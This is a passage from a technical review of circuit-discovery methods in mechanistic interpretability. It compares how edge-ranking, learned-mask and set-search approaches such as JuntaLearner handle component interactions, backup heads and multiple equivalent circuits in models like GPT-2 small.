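Taking the highest-scoring edges can also leave some of them unconnected to the input or the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the logits, adding high-scoring edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit. This gave more faithful circuits than taking the top edges by absolute score.

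Nikankin and colleagues tried to improve this step in three ways. They recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the data and discarded edges whose scores had an unstable sign. In GPT-2 small on IOI, the scores of 9.1% of edges changed sign across resamples. They also reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. Finally, they used integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to find the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges. This gave much higher totals than the greedy method but hardly improved faithfulness. They attribute this to inaccurate scores, though even exact scores need not add up to the effect of a set of edges.

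Suppose removing heads A and B together lowers the output by 1. If either head is enough on its own, removing just one has no effect, so both score 0 and rank last. If the network needs both, each scores 1, and their scores add up to twice their joint effect. The top two heads are then the right circuit, but a breaking set needs only one of them. Likewise, all three edges in Somani's quotation-mark circuit would get the same high score, although removing any one of them is enough to break it.

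A ranking is still useful as the removal order for the binary search and greedy passes described earlier. If binary search from the bottom of the list leaves 400 edges of GPT-2 small, a greedy pass over them takes only 400 more runs per prompt. But if the ranking puts an essential edge near the bottom, binary search may remove almost nothing, and the greedy pass must test nearly every edge in the network.

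## Searching over sets when components interact

Scores for single components mislead when a set's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects. That difference is the interaction. For two components A and B,

interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching A − effect of patching B.

The table gives the output of three tiny networks for every combination of values, where 1 is the full answer and 0 is no answer.

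| A | B | OR: either is enough | AND: both are needed | Sum: each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| clean | corrupted | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and denoising from the bottom row. In the OR network, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for noising and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for denoising. The AND network swaps these values, and the sum has no interaction in either direction. Noising one component at a time therefore misses OR pairs, and denoising one at a time misses AND pairs.

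*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and sum gates. By its analysis, the smallest circuit that keeps the answer needs every input of each AND and each sum, but only one input of each OR. The smallest set whose removal disables every gate must include every input of each OR and each sum, but only one input of each AND. Of each OR's inputs, ACDC with noising keeps only the last one it tests, and attribution patching, which scores edges in the intact network, keeps none. The paper defines no NOT gate, so its scheme covers the earlier XOR network only if sums may have negative terms.

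### Two stones and one bottle

Philosophers call a version of this problem preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's stone would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

Aaron Mueller's 2024 workshop paper, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, raised the same problem for neural networks. According to a summary by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, testing components one at a time can miss causes, and the components' individual effects do not necessarily add up to the effect of the whole circuit.

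Preemption differs slightly from the OR network, where both components produce the answer in the clean run, because Billy's stone never hits anything. The stone's counterpart in a network is a dormant backup, a component that stays inactive as long as the primary one works. Noising the backup changes nothing because it is already inactive. Denoising it also changes nothing, because its clean value is the inactive one. Running both tests on every component exposes all the pairs in the table but can still miss a dormant backup, which becomes active only when the primary is removed and the rest of the network has recomputed.

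### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind in the IOI circuit in 2022. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when one layer of a language model is ablated, later layers can compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of this kind of self-repair to layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, so removing one contribution can change the size of the others.

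Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the IOI backup heads compensate. Removing the three primary copying heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing primaries and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, so they are not fully dormant.

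To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the primaries first:

1. Ablate each remaining head in the intact model and measure how much the output distribution changes.
2. Ablate the primaries, then ablate each remaining head again on top of that.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

The growth captures interactions of every order. If S is the set of primaries and u is another head, then

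effect of u without S − effect of u with S = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over every non-empty subset R of S,

where I is the part of a set's joint effect on the logits that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. With three primaries the sum has seven terms, and the method gets the total without measuring any of them separately. It can't tell the terms apart, though, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

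In GPT-2 small, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone, and 76% when heads were ranked by the size of their effect after the primaries were removed. The result depends on removing the right primaries. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real primaries in depth and in the damage they caused. With those sets removed instead, backups outranked other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the figure for the real primaries from 94% to 98%, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

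They also checked that the selected heads do the repairing. After removing the primaries, they froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model so that those heads could not react. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by a further 0.27, though this figure varied a lot.

Conditional co-ablation needs someone to supply the primaries, which is a weakness because few behaviours have been studied as closely as IOI. The simpler ranking by effect after removal also did better on one test of completeness, which compares how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the primaries. The simpler ranking cut the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.18, while conditional co-ablation cut it to 0.24. On a wider set of mechanisms, growth agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was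 only 0.12.

### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

If a group of components is small enough, every subset can be tested. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) took ten heads from the IOI circuit and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 ways of leaving some on and replacing the rest with their averages. Each pair of heads has 256 contexts, one for each combination of the other eight. In each context, a pair is synergistic if switching on both heads increases the logit difference by more than the sum of their separate effects, and redundant if it increases it by less. Aghilar and colleagues record each pair's largest synergy and largest redundancy across all contexts.

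Synergy exceeded redundancy in 35 of the 45 pairs. It was strongest between an induction head, which helps detect the repeated name, and the heads that steer attention away from that name (0.383 on average, with a redundancy of 0.003). These heads work in sequence, so an AND-like relation makes sense. The most redundant pair was the same induction head and a head that detects duplicate tokens (0.226, with no synergy). Both detect the repetition, which suggests an OR-like relation.

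The evidence for the copying heads is less clear. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of them as mainly redundant, but their figures for the ten heads show more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165). In a run with 26 heads, redundancy (0.236) was slightly higher than synergy (0.203). Because each figure is a maximum over contexts, one unusual combination of ablated heads can determine it.

They also report that patching one head at a time barely detects some heads. One copying head lowers the logit difference by 0.24 when it is the only one of the ten left on, but raises it by 0.78 in its best context. The first figure is not the usual noising score, however, because it is measured with the other nine heads off. Those nine include the heads that determine which name it copies, so its poor result is unsurprising.

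Testing every pair wouldn't be enough either. Aghilar and colleagues use the XOR of three random bits as an example. The answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 until all three bits are known, so a search that starts from the empty set and stops at pairs would find no effect.

### Learned masks

Testing every subset is feasible for ten heads but not for 32,491 edges. One way to search among so many edges is to train a mask, a set of on–off switches with one per edge. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) works this way. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu et al., 2024) extended the idea with DiscoGP, which learns switches for individual weights as well as edges.

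Each switch has a trainable number that sets its probability of being on. Every training step draws a mask, runs the masked network and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent to reduce

L = L(faithful) + λ₁ · L(complete) + λ₂ · L(sparse).

The first term is small when the circuit gives the full model's answer. The second is small when the rest of the model, run without the circuit, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The third is the expected share of switches that are on. All the switches change together, so the method evaluates each edge together with many others. The second term favors including both inputs of an OR, which the first and third terms alone would discourage.

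On IOI, DiscoGP kept 2.0% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights in GPT-2 small, and the circuit chose the right name every time. The rest of the model, with the circuit removed, was right 49% of the time, which is chance. An ACDC circuit with 2.5% of the edges was right 52% of the time. That comparison is unfair to ACDC, because Yu and colleagues set everything outside each circuit to zero when scoring it, while ACDC had selected its edges using values from corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues showed that such a mismatch can greatly lower a circuit's score. Switching single weights on and off also gives DiscoGP's optimiser a lot of freedom, so some of the accuracy may come from assembling a working subnetwork that the full model doesn't use in that form.

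Chen and colleagues go after the missing OR inputs by running noising and denoising together. For a learned mask, they add the two losses. They can then sort the edges by comparing the circuits that the two tests find separately:

- An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND.
- An edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR.
- An edge that both find belongs to a sum.

The sorting is reliable only if the two circuits are equally fine-grained. If the noising circuit is much larger, edges whose effects simply add will appear only in that circuit and be mistaken for AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges. In the IOI circuit, the edges entering an AND typically came from heads with different functions, while those entering an OR almost always came from heads with the same function, which is consistent with those heads acting as backups for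 one another.

Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a circuit of the same number of edges found by noising alone. The combined circuits were also more repeatable: for Edge Pruning at 2,000 edges on IOI, two noising circuits from different random seeds differed by about 195 more edges, on average, than two combined ones. Faithfulness hardly changed, as expected from the analysis of the gates, because one input per OR is enough to keep the answer. Neither test alone finds a fully dormant backup, so combining them doesn't guarantee finding one.

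### Redundant head sets and a trained pruning policy

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, build redundancy into the definition of a minimal set. They want the smallest set H of attention heads such that, after H is removed, restoring any K of its heads recovers enough of the performance. Taken literally, any set of exactly K heads meets this condition, because restoring all K gives back the full model. The definition must also require that the network does poorly without H, which they list as a property.

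Their search in Gemma-9B first ablates windows of five adjacent layers to find the quarter of the layers that matter most. It then restores random subsets of the heads in those layers, ten at a time, and permanently discards the worst subset if it falls below the threshold. This can discard useful heads, because a subset with only one head of an AND pair looks worthless.

The threshold was also low. In the arithmetic task, accuracy was 0.99 for the full model and 0.55 without the selected layers, and ten heads had to recover only a quarter of that gap, for an accuracy of 0.66. These are accuracies of a linear classifier that reads the model's last layer, so the test measures what information is present there, not what the model answers. The set of heads found varied across 20 trials. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that several equivalent sets may exist, but sampling noise could also explain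 much of the variation, because each step used ten samples.

In MechRL, Khadka tried to learn the search procedure with reinforcement learning. The policy takes a graph of edges as input and at each step either stops, cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or cuts every edge leaving one component. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and drops sharply if faithfulness falls below a target. When the policy cuts a batch, it rescores the remaining edges after each choice, so that it can learn to avoid removing two edges that matter only together.

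Khadka trained one policy on twelve variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours. The policy found circuits with faithfulness scores of at least 0.83, and brief extra training on each behaviour raised the lowest score to 0.89. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours compared. On the tenth, recalling capital cities, its faithfulness never exceeded 0.72. On IOI, ACDC's circuit had 211 edges and the policy's had 1,123, but the policy's was more faithful (0.96 against 0.90). The policy used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour and ACDC used between 3,400 and 20,000, but training the policy had already taken about 600,000.

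Khadka first ranks all the edges with EAP-IG and passes only the top 3,000 to the policy, which excludes most of the network. An edge from a dormant backup component scores near zero in such a ranking, so it can be removed before the search over sets begins. The prefilter also ruled out induction, whose circuit became faithful only with about 16,000 candidate edges.

### JuntaLearner and witnesses

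JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues published in October 2026, returns to the stones and the bottle. Suppose we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never hits. Then the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, and her throw counts as a cause again. In the theory of actual causality, whatever is held fixed in this way is called a witness. In a network, a witness is a component downstream of the patched set M that the researcher pins to its value from the starting prompt, so that it can't compensate. For noising,

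effect of M given W = output(M clean, W clean) − output(M corrupted, W clean),

with both runs on the clean prompt and every other component free to recompute.

Since nobody knows in advance which witnesses to pin, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average this effect over many random choices of M and W, and call the result the witness-integrated set effect. In GPT-2 small on IOI, it reverses the ranking of the backup heads and the primary copying heads. Scored alone, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the primaries 0.14. With witnesses, the primaries had 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Both rankings can be right, because 0.14 measures what the model loses when the primaries fail and the backups can react, while 1.16 measures what the primaries contribute when the backups often can't.

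Estimating the average by brute sampling takes too many runs in a large model, so JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every attention head a trainable score, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and take the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to get a batch of sets.
3. Draw witnesses for each set at random from the heads downstream, or use none.
4. Patch each set on the same prompts and measure how far the logit difference falls.
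5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that sets with large effects become more likely.
6. Reduce k once the leading heads stop changing or the steps allotted to that size run out.

In GPT-2 small, the set sizes were 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. Starting with large sets makes it possible to draw a primary head and its backup together. A random draw of 20 of the 144 heads contains any given pair about once in 54 tries. Smaller sets then help to separate the heads that matter from those that were only drawn alongside them. The final ranking sums each head's gradients over the whole run, with outliers capped, because the optimiser rescales its updates and the trained scores no longer reflect the size of the effects.

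Vaidyanathan and colleagues also introduced two measures. The first, which they call "kill", is the damage from patching the circuit as a share of the damage from patching every candidate head. The second, "net", tests whether the damage is specific to the task:

net = min(1, kill on this task) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task).

If patching a circuit removes 90% of the effect on its own task and 20%, 10%, 0% and −30% on four others, the net score is 0.9 − (0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.83. The 30% improvement on the last task counts as zero.

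They tested five tasks in each of three models, up to Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below average over circuit sizes in a way that favours small circuits and gives no credit above 1:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
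| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

(Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG rank heads by signed effect here, which worked better than ranking by absolute size.)

The top row overstates JuntaLearner's performance, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose each tuned setting by the same score that they report. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores about the same as exact patching of single heads, even though interactions are supposed to make that method fail. Its clearer advantage is speed in large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. In the two smaller models, however, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

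Matryoshka Attribution beat the one-setting version of JuntaLearner on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 cases but lost on kill in 12 and on net in 13. Matryoshka Attribution trains by keeping a set of components and patching everything else, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the set itself, and each does best on the measure closest to its training. EAP-IG's results show why specificity needs a separate test. In Qwen3-1.7B, it matched the strongest methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because it ranked many of the same heads highest for different tasks.

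None of the three standard settings pins any witnesses. Pinning all of them lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. Pinning probably lowers scores because it blocks ordinary influence along with compensation. The IOI heads that steer attention affect the answer through the copying heads, so pinning the copying heads makes the steering heads appear to have no effect. Pinning also creates combinations of activations that no prompt would produce, a problem that Grant and colleagues raised.

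Shrinking the sets helped more consistently. It improved the predicted scores in all three models compared with training on single heads throughout, though each improvement was smaller than the uncertainty in its estimate.

### Why the result may not be minimal

None of these searches guarantees a minimal set in any of the four senses. Learned masks and JuntaLearner follow gradients, so they can settle on a good set when a better one exists. Their sparsity pressure or size schedule also doesn't test whether part of the final circuit could be removed.

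JuntaLearner is further restricted because it returns a ranking, so each circuit must contain all the smaller ones. Suppose removing head X eliminates 40% of the answer, while heads A and B can each compensate for the other's removal, but removing both eliminates all of it. The most damaging single head is X, but the most damaging pair is {A, B}, so no ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

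The candidate pool also limits what a search can find. The main JuntaLearner experiments, conditional co-ablation and K-MSHC all search only over attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their removal tests, even on the benchmark that includes them, because patching the first MLP block of GPT-2 small destroyed performance on every task. The original IOI study had found the same uninformative breaking set.

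## Whether different minimal sets explain the same answer

Even a search that always returned a minimal set might return a different one on its next run. In the XOR network described earlier, {v1} and {v2, v4} both keep the right answer and neither contains a smaller set that does, yet they have no component in common. If language models are like this, passing a test may be weak evidence about how a model gets its answer. The argument has three steps:

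1. Two sets of components pass the same test.
2. They have so little in common that they can't both be the mechanism behind the answer.
3. So passing the test does not make a set the mechanism.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise holds more often when the test is less strict, because more sets pass a test that compares only two names than one that compares the whole output. The second premise is more doubtful. If heads A and B each supply the name, {A} and {B} are both circuits, but the mechanism is redundant and includes both heads. Two sets of edges may also carry the same computation by slightly different routes.

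The interpretation of different minimal sets also depends on whether they break the answer or keep it. If a network needs both A and B, then {A} and {B} are separate breaking sets, but the only circuit is {A, B}. We should therefore expect a single mechanism with several necessary parts to have breaking sets that share no components, so circuits that share none are better evidence of alternative routes.

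### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and had learned to compute XOR. They ran each possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

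They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If anything above 0 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts as "on", it is an AND gate. A reading of a whole circuit is valid if each neuron's gate follows from the gates that feed it. The circuits had an average of 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

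Méloux and colleagues got a similar result when they started from the algorithm instead. They took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the formulas' intermediate steps should. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Both figures are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models do many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative readings than their size suggests.

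These totals make the explanations look more different than they are. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they differ in the algorithm or its location. They also did not restrict the 85 circuits to minimal ones, so a circuit with an idle extra connection counts separately. In the earlier XOR example, 16 sets passed but only five were subset-minimal. Méloux and colleagues reply that an extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and that selecting for sparsity did not leave a single explanation in their experiments.

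### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

The same question arises for a real language model in Goodfire's *Lion King* demonstration, where another group of neurons might also have changed "Scar" to "Simba". To answer the *Lion King* question, the model has to get from the film to its main character (Simba), and from him to his father's killer (Scar). Yavuz could not fit Qwen3-32B into the available GPU memory, so the study used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and 20 two-step questions of this kind. The models answered about half correctly, and Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 per model on which the right answer had a clear lead.

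For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first-step question, to which the answer is "Simba". An answer flips when the logit of the intermediate name rises above that of the final answer. Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. With only 4,096 subsets per group, Yavuz could test them all:

| Model | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest flipping subset, by question | Questions with non-overlapping flipping subsets |
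|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 of 8 |

For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subsets had four, eight and seven neurons. Changing the answer never required all 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the answer flipped, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change it.

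Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, so this split is exploratory. But it is what we would expect if the neurons' effects add together. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.6. If the lead is 3, any six neurons flip the answer, and so do the other six. If the lead is 5, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine have at least six in common, so the explanation can look unique even though each neuron has the same effect as before.

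The measured effects were close to additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction. Since these subsets are breaking sets, the results fit just one mechanism to which many neurons each contribute a little.

Yavuz intervened only at the last token and chose the 12 neurons by their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. The evidence for the non-overlapping subsets comes from logits rather than generated text. Yavuz did generate text for four of Qwen's four-neuron subsets on the *Lion King* question, and all four produced "Simba", but they shared the same two neurons. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so these results don't show how many of them were necessary.

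### Circuits trained to differ

Stronger evidence for alternative routes would be two circuits that each keep the answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such pairs directly. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who sorted edges into AND and OR gates.) They first trained a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small with DiscoGP, then trained a second mask with an added penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges:

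penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) · Σ p(e), summed over every edge e in the first circuit,

where p(e) is the probability that the second mask keeps e.

On IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice the chance level, although Chen and colleagues call it close to chance.

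The low figure depends on the penalty and on counting edges rather than nodes. Two circuits trained without the penalty from different random seeds shared 18.5% of their edges. The two penalised circuits contained 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, and the overlap between those nodes was 64%, so they differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

The two circuits are also probably not independent routes. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained, but the model was right on only 46% of sentences, no better than guessing. Either the second circuit needs some of the 96 shared edges, or the roughly 30,000 other edges interfere with it. DiscoGP favors this result because it rewards circuits whose removal reduces the model to chance accuracy. Each circuit is then also a breaking set. Under a monotonic test, every circuit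 must share at least one component with every breaking set, so two such circuits must share at least one edge, though they may share few.

Twenty runs with the penalty produced circuits of about 930 edges each. Together they used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in all of them. This small overlap is weak evidence that the circuits differ, because an intersection of 20 sets shrinks quickly even when the sets are similar. An edge that each run has an 80% chance of keeping has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. More importantly, the model produced the right name more than 90% of the time with only the 11 shared edges.

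### How the search and the test affect overlap

Part of the variation comes from arbitrary choices in the search. ACDC normally tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled this order without changing the threshold. With values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. With zeros, they averaged 2,195 edges, of which 302 appeared in every run. Some of this variation is expected, because ACDC with noising keeps only the input it tests last in each OR, so a new order can select a different backup.

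A stricter test makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning masks on IOI with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. Much of the variation under the first objective therefore arises because it doesn't constrain the rest of the output distribution.

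Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's effect is a sum, and different sums can have the same total. With contributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3} both give 5 and have nothing in common. For circuits of s edges chosen from E, the proof divides the possible outputs into small cells of width δ. If no edge contributes more than B to any output value, and the test records D values in total, there are at most

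(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and have nearly the same output. A stronger version of this condition guarantees that the two have few edges in common.

GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹³⁷ possible circuits of 1,000 edges. If a test records one score per prompt and sorts each score into one of ten ranges, at least two circuits must match on every prompt, even with 1,900 prompts, because there are more circuits than possible combinations of results. If the test records all 50,257 logits instead, a single prompt has far more possible combinations than there are circuits, so this counting argument no longer guarantees a match. This agrees with the Edge Pruning results.

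The proof has two weak points. It treats the edges' contributions as additive even when a circuit leaves out about 97% of the edges, which is far from the model in which those contributions were defined. Also, two circuits in the same cell match each other, but the proof only assumes that the pruned networks stay close to the full model. Chen and colleagues attribute the matches to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, but the argument uses only the fact that contributions add.

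### Three edges on one path

Within the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still worked. They found three edges that choose the right name in 86.7% of sentences when everything else is set to zero. The edges form a single path from the token input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the logits. They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

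| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no single edge is indispensable holds for the full model but not for the three-edge circuit, where removing any edge disconnects the output from the input sentence.

The results for pairs are hard to explain. Removing one edge already closes the path, so the drop to 31% when a second is removed must come from the edges' other effects. This is plausible for the first edge, because the first MLP block feeds nearly every later component. But once the last edge is removed, the middle one can affect the answer only through the few components after the head. Yet removing it then lowers the score by 68 percentage points, compared with 0.1 when the last edge is in place. All three pairs also give almost the same score,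 well below the 50% expected from guessing, as if the model needed any two of the three edges. Chen and colleagues don't explain these results, and the experiment needs repeating before it can support any claim about redundancy.

There is a plausible explanation for how the path works alone, though Chen and colleagues did not test it. The path reaches only the value input of this head, which Wang and colleagues had identified as one of the two that suppress the copied name. With its query and key inputs at zero, the head should attend equally to every earlier position, so it would suppress each name once per mention. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would be suppressed less and score higher. If this is right, the smallest known circuit for IOI gets the answer from a head that normally suppresses it.

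The three edges do seem important as a group. Without them, the accuracy of the 20 circuits fell to 52% on average, and DiscoGP found no circuit above 80% when these edges were excluded. It succeeded only when Chen and colleagues split the task by word order, with the right name always first or always second. But a circuit given only one word order can pick a name by its position, without detecting which name is repeated, so these circuits may have solved an easier task.

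### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues compared what different circuits do as well as which edges they contain. In their copying task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten more words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

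The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference between same-band and different-band overlap was small but statistically significant in every model, so a researcher who compared only edges could conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

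Several tests count against that conclusion. Circuits found on one band generally worked on the others, although in the largest model, circuits from the more common words were right on only 72% of the rarer ones, possibly because those circuits were smaller. Edges found in only one condition could not perform the task by themselves. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81–97% as much as on their own band. Only 1–2% of these single-condition edges appeared in all three runs. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands and found no reliable sign of separate computations.

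The accuracy that the common core recovered depended heavily on how the core was defined. Edges present in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Edges present in most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. A core can therefore look inadequate because one run replaced an edge with an equivalent. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Because their circuits were not trained to avoid one another, a strong majority core does not rule out the low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found.

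These comparisons depend on scoring the circuit's actual edges. Many studies instead score by source component, so the test keeps all of a head's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them, even just one of 300. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Under such a test, almost any circuit can appear faithful, and the differences between circuits disappear.

Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect separate mechanisms, since a failure to find them would otherwise mean little. They trained small transformers that either copied a word from the prompt or recalled a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and it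 did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

### Removing a circuit and searching again

Another approach is to delete the first circuit and look for a second. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for sentences where the next noun should be a person ("The bridge was inspected by the") or a thing ("The bridge was flooded by the"). They used EAP-IG to find circuits with a faithfulness of at least 85% in GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

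Disabling the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to between 1% and 6%, while disabling other groups of 20 from the top 200 left it at 58% or higher. Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and searched again, and the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.04%. The best new circuit reached 5.6% when they removed only the top 20 connections.

Punzo and colleagues found no backup, but this may be because the removal cut off the information at its source. Each pair of sentences differs only in the verb, so the model can get the relevant information only from that word. Much of that information passes through the first MLP block, and one of the highest-scoring connections runs from the token input to that block. Without this connection, later routes have little information to use, however many there are. After the top 20 connections were removed, the whole remaining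 network was no more faithful than the best circuit the second search found in it. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a more widely distributed backup, or one that a different search objective would reveal, could still exist.

Repeated EAP-IG searches on different samples of sentences gave circuits that shared 80–100% of their connections. Chen and colleagues found far less overlap, but EAP-IG scores each connection separately and involves no random training, so its rankings can be stable even if many other circuits would pass the test.

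The two studies' removal results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, deleting one circuit left the network unable to do the task. Chen and colleagues let their second circuit share a few edges with the first, while Punzo and colleagues allowed no shared edges.

### Many mechanisms or many descriptions of one

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has several competing mechanisms, all active while the model runs normally. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model performs one computation, and that each search finds one of the many sets of edges that can perform it. Both teams found circuits with different edges and similar accuracy, but they disagree about when two such circuits count as the same mechanism.

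Chen and colleagues are right almost by definition if a mechanism is a particular set of edges, but if it is a computation, they still need to show that their circuits compute different things. They report that the circuits distribute their edges differently across the layers, which is a difference in structure and doesn't show a difference in computation. And because they tested each circuit with everything else switched off, the results don't establish that all the circuits are active in the intact model.

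A better test would use inputs on which the candidate computations give different answers. One IOI circuit might count how often each name occurs, while another identifies the giver. Both output "Mary" on the usual sentences. If a sentence mentioned both names twice, the first circuit would not favor either name, but the second would still output "Mary". Chen and colleagues scored their IOI circuits only on the standard templates, which can't distinguish between the two.

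The opposite mistake is also possible, since a single component can do different things on different prompts. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, which found that the same name-copying head in IOI can carry entirely different signals depending on the sentence template. Two circuits with identical edges might therefore perform different computations.

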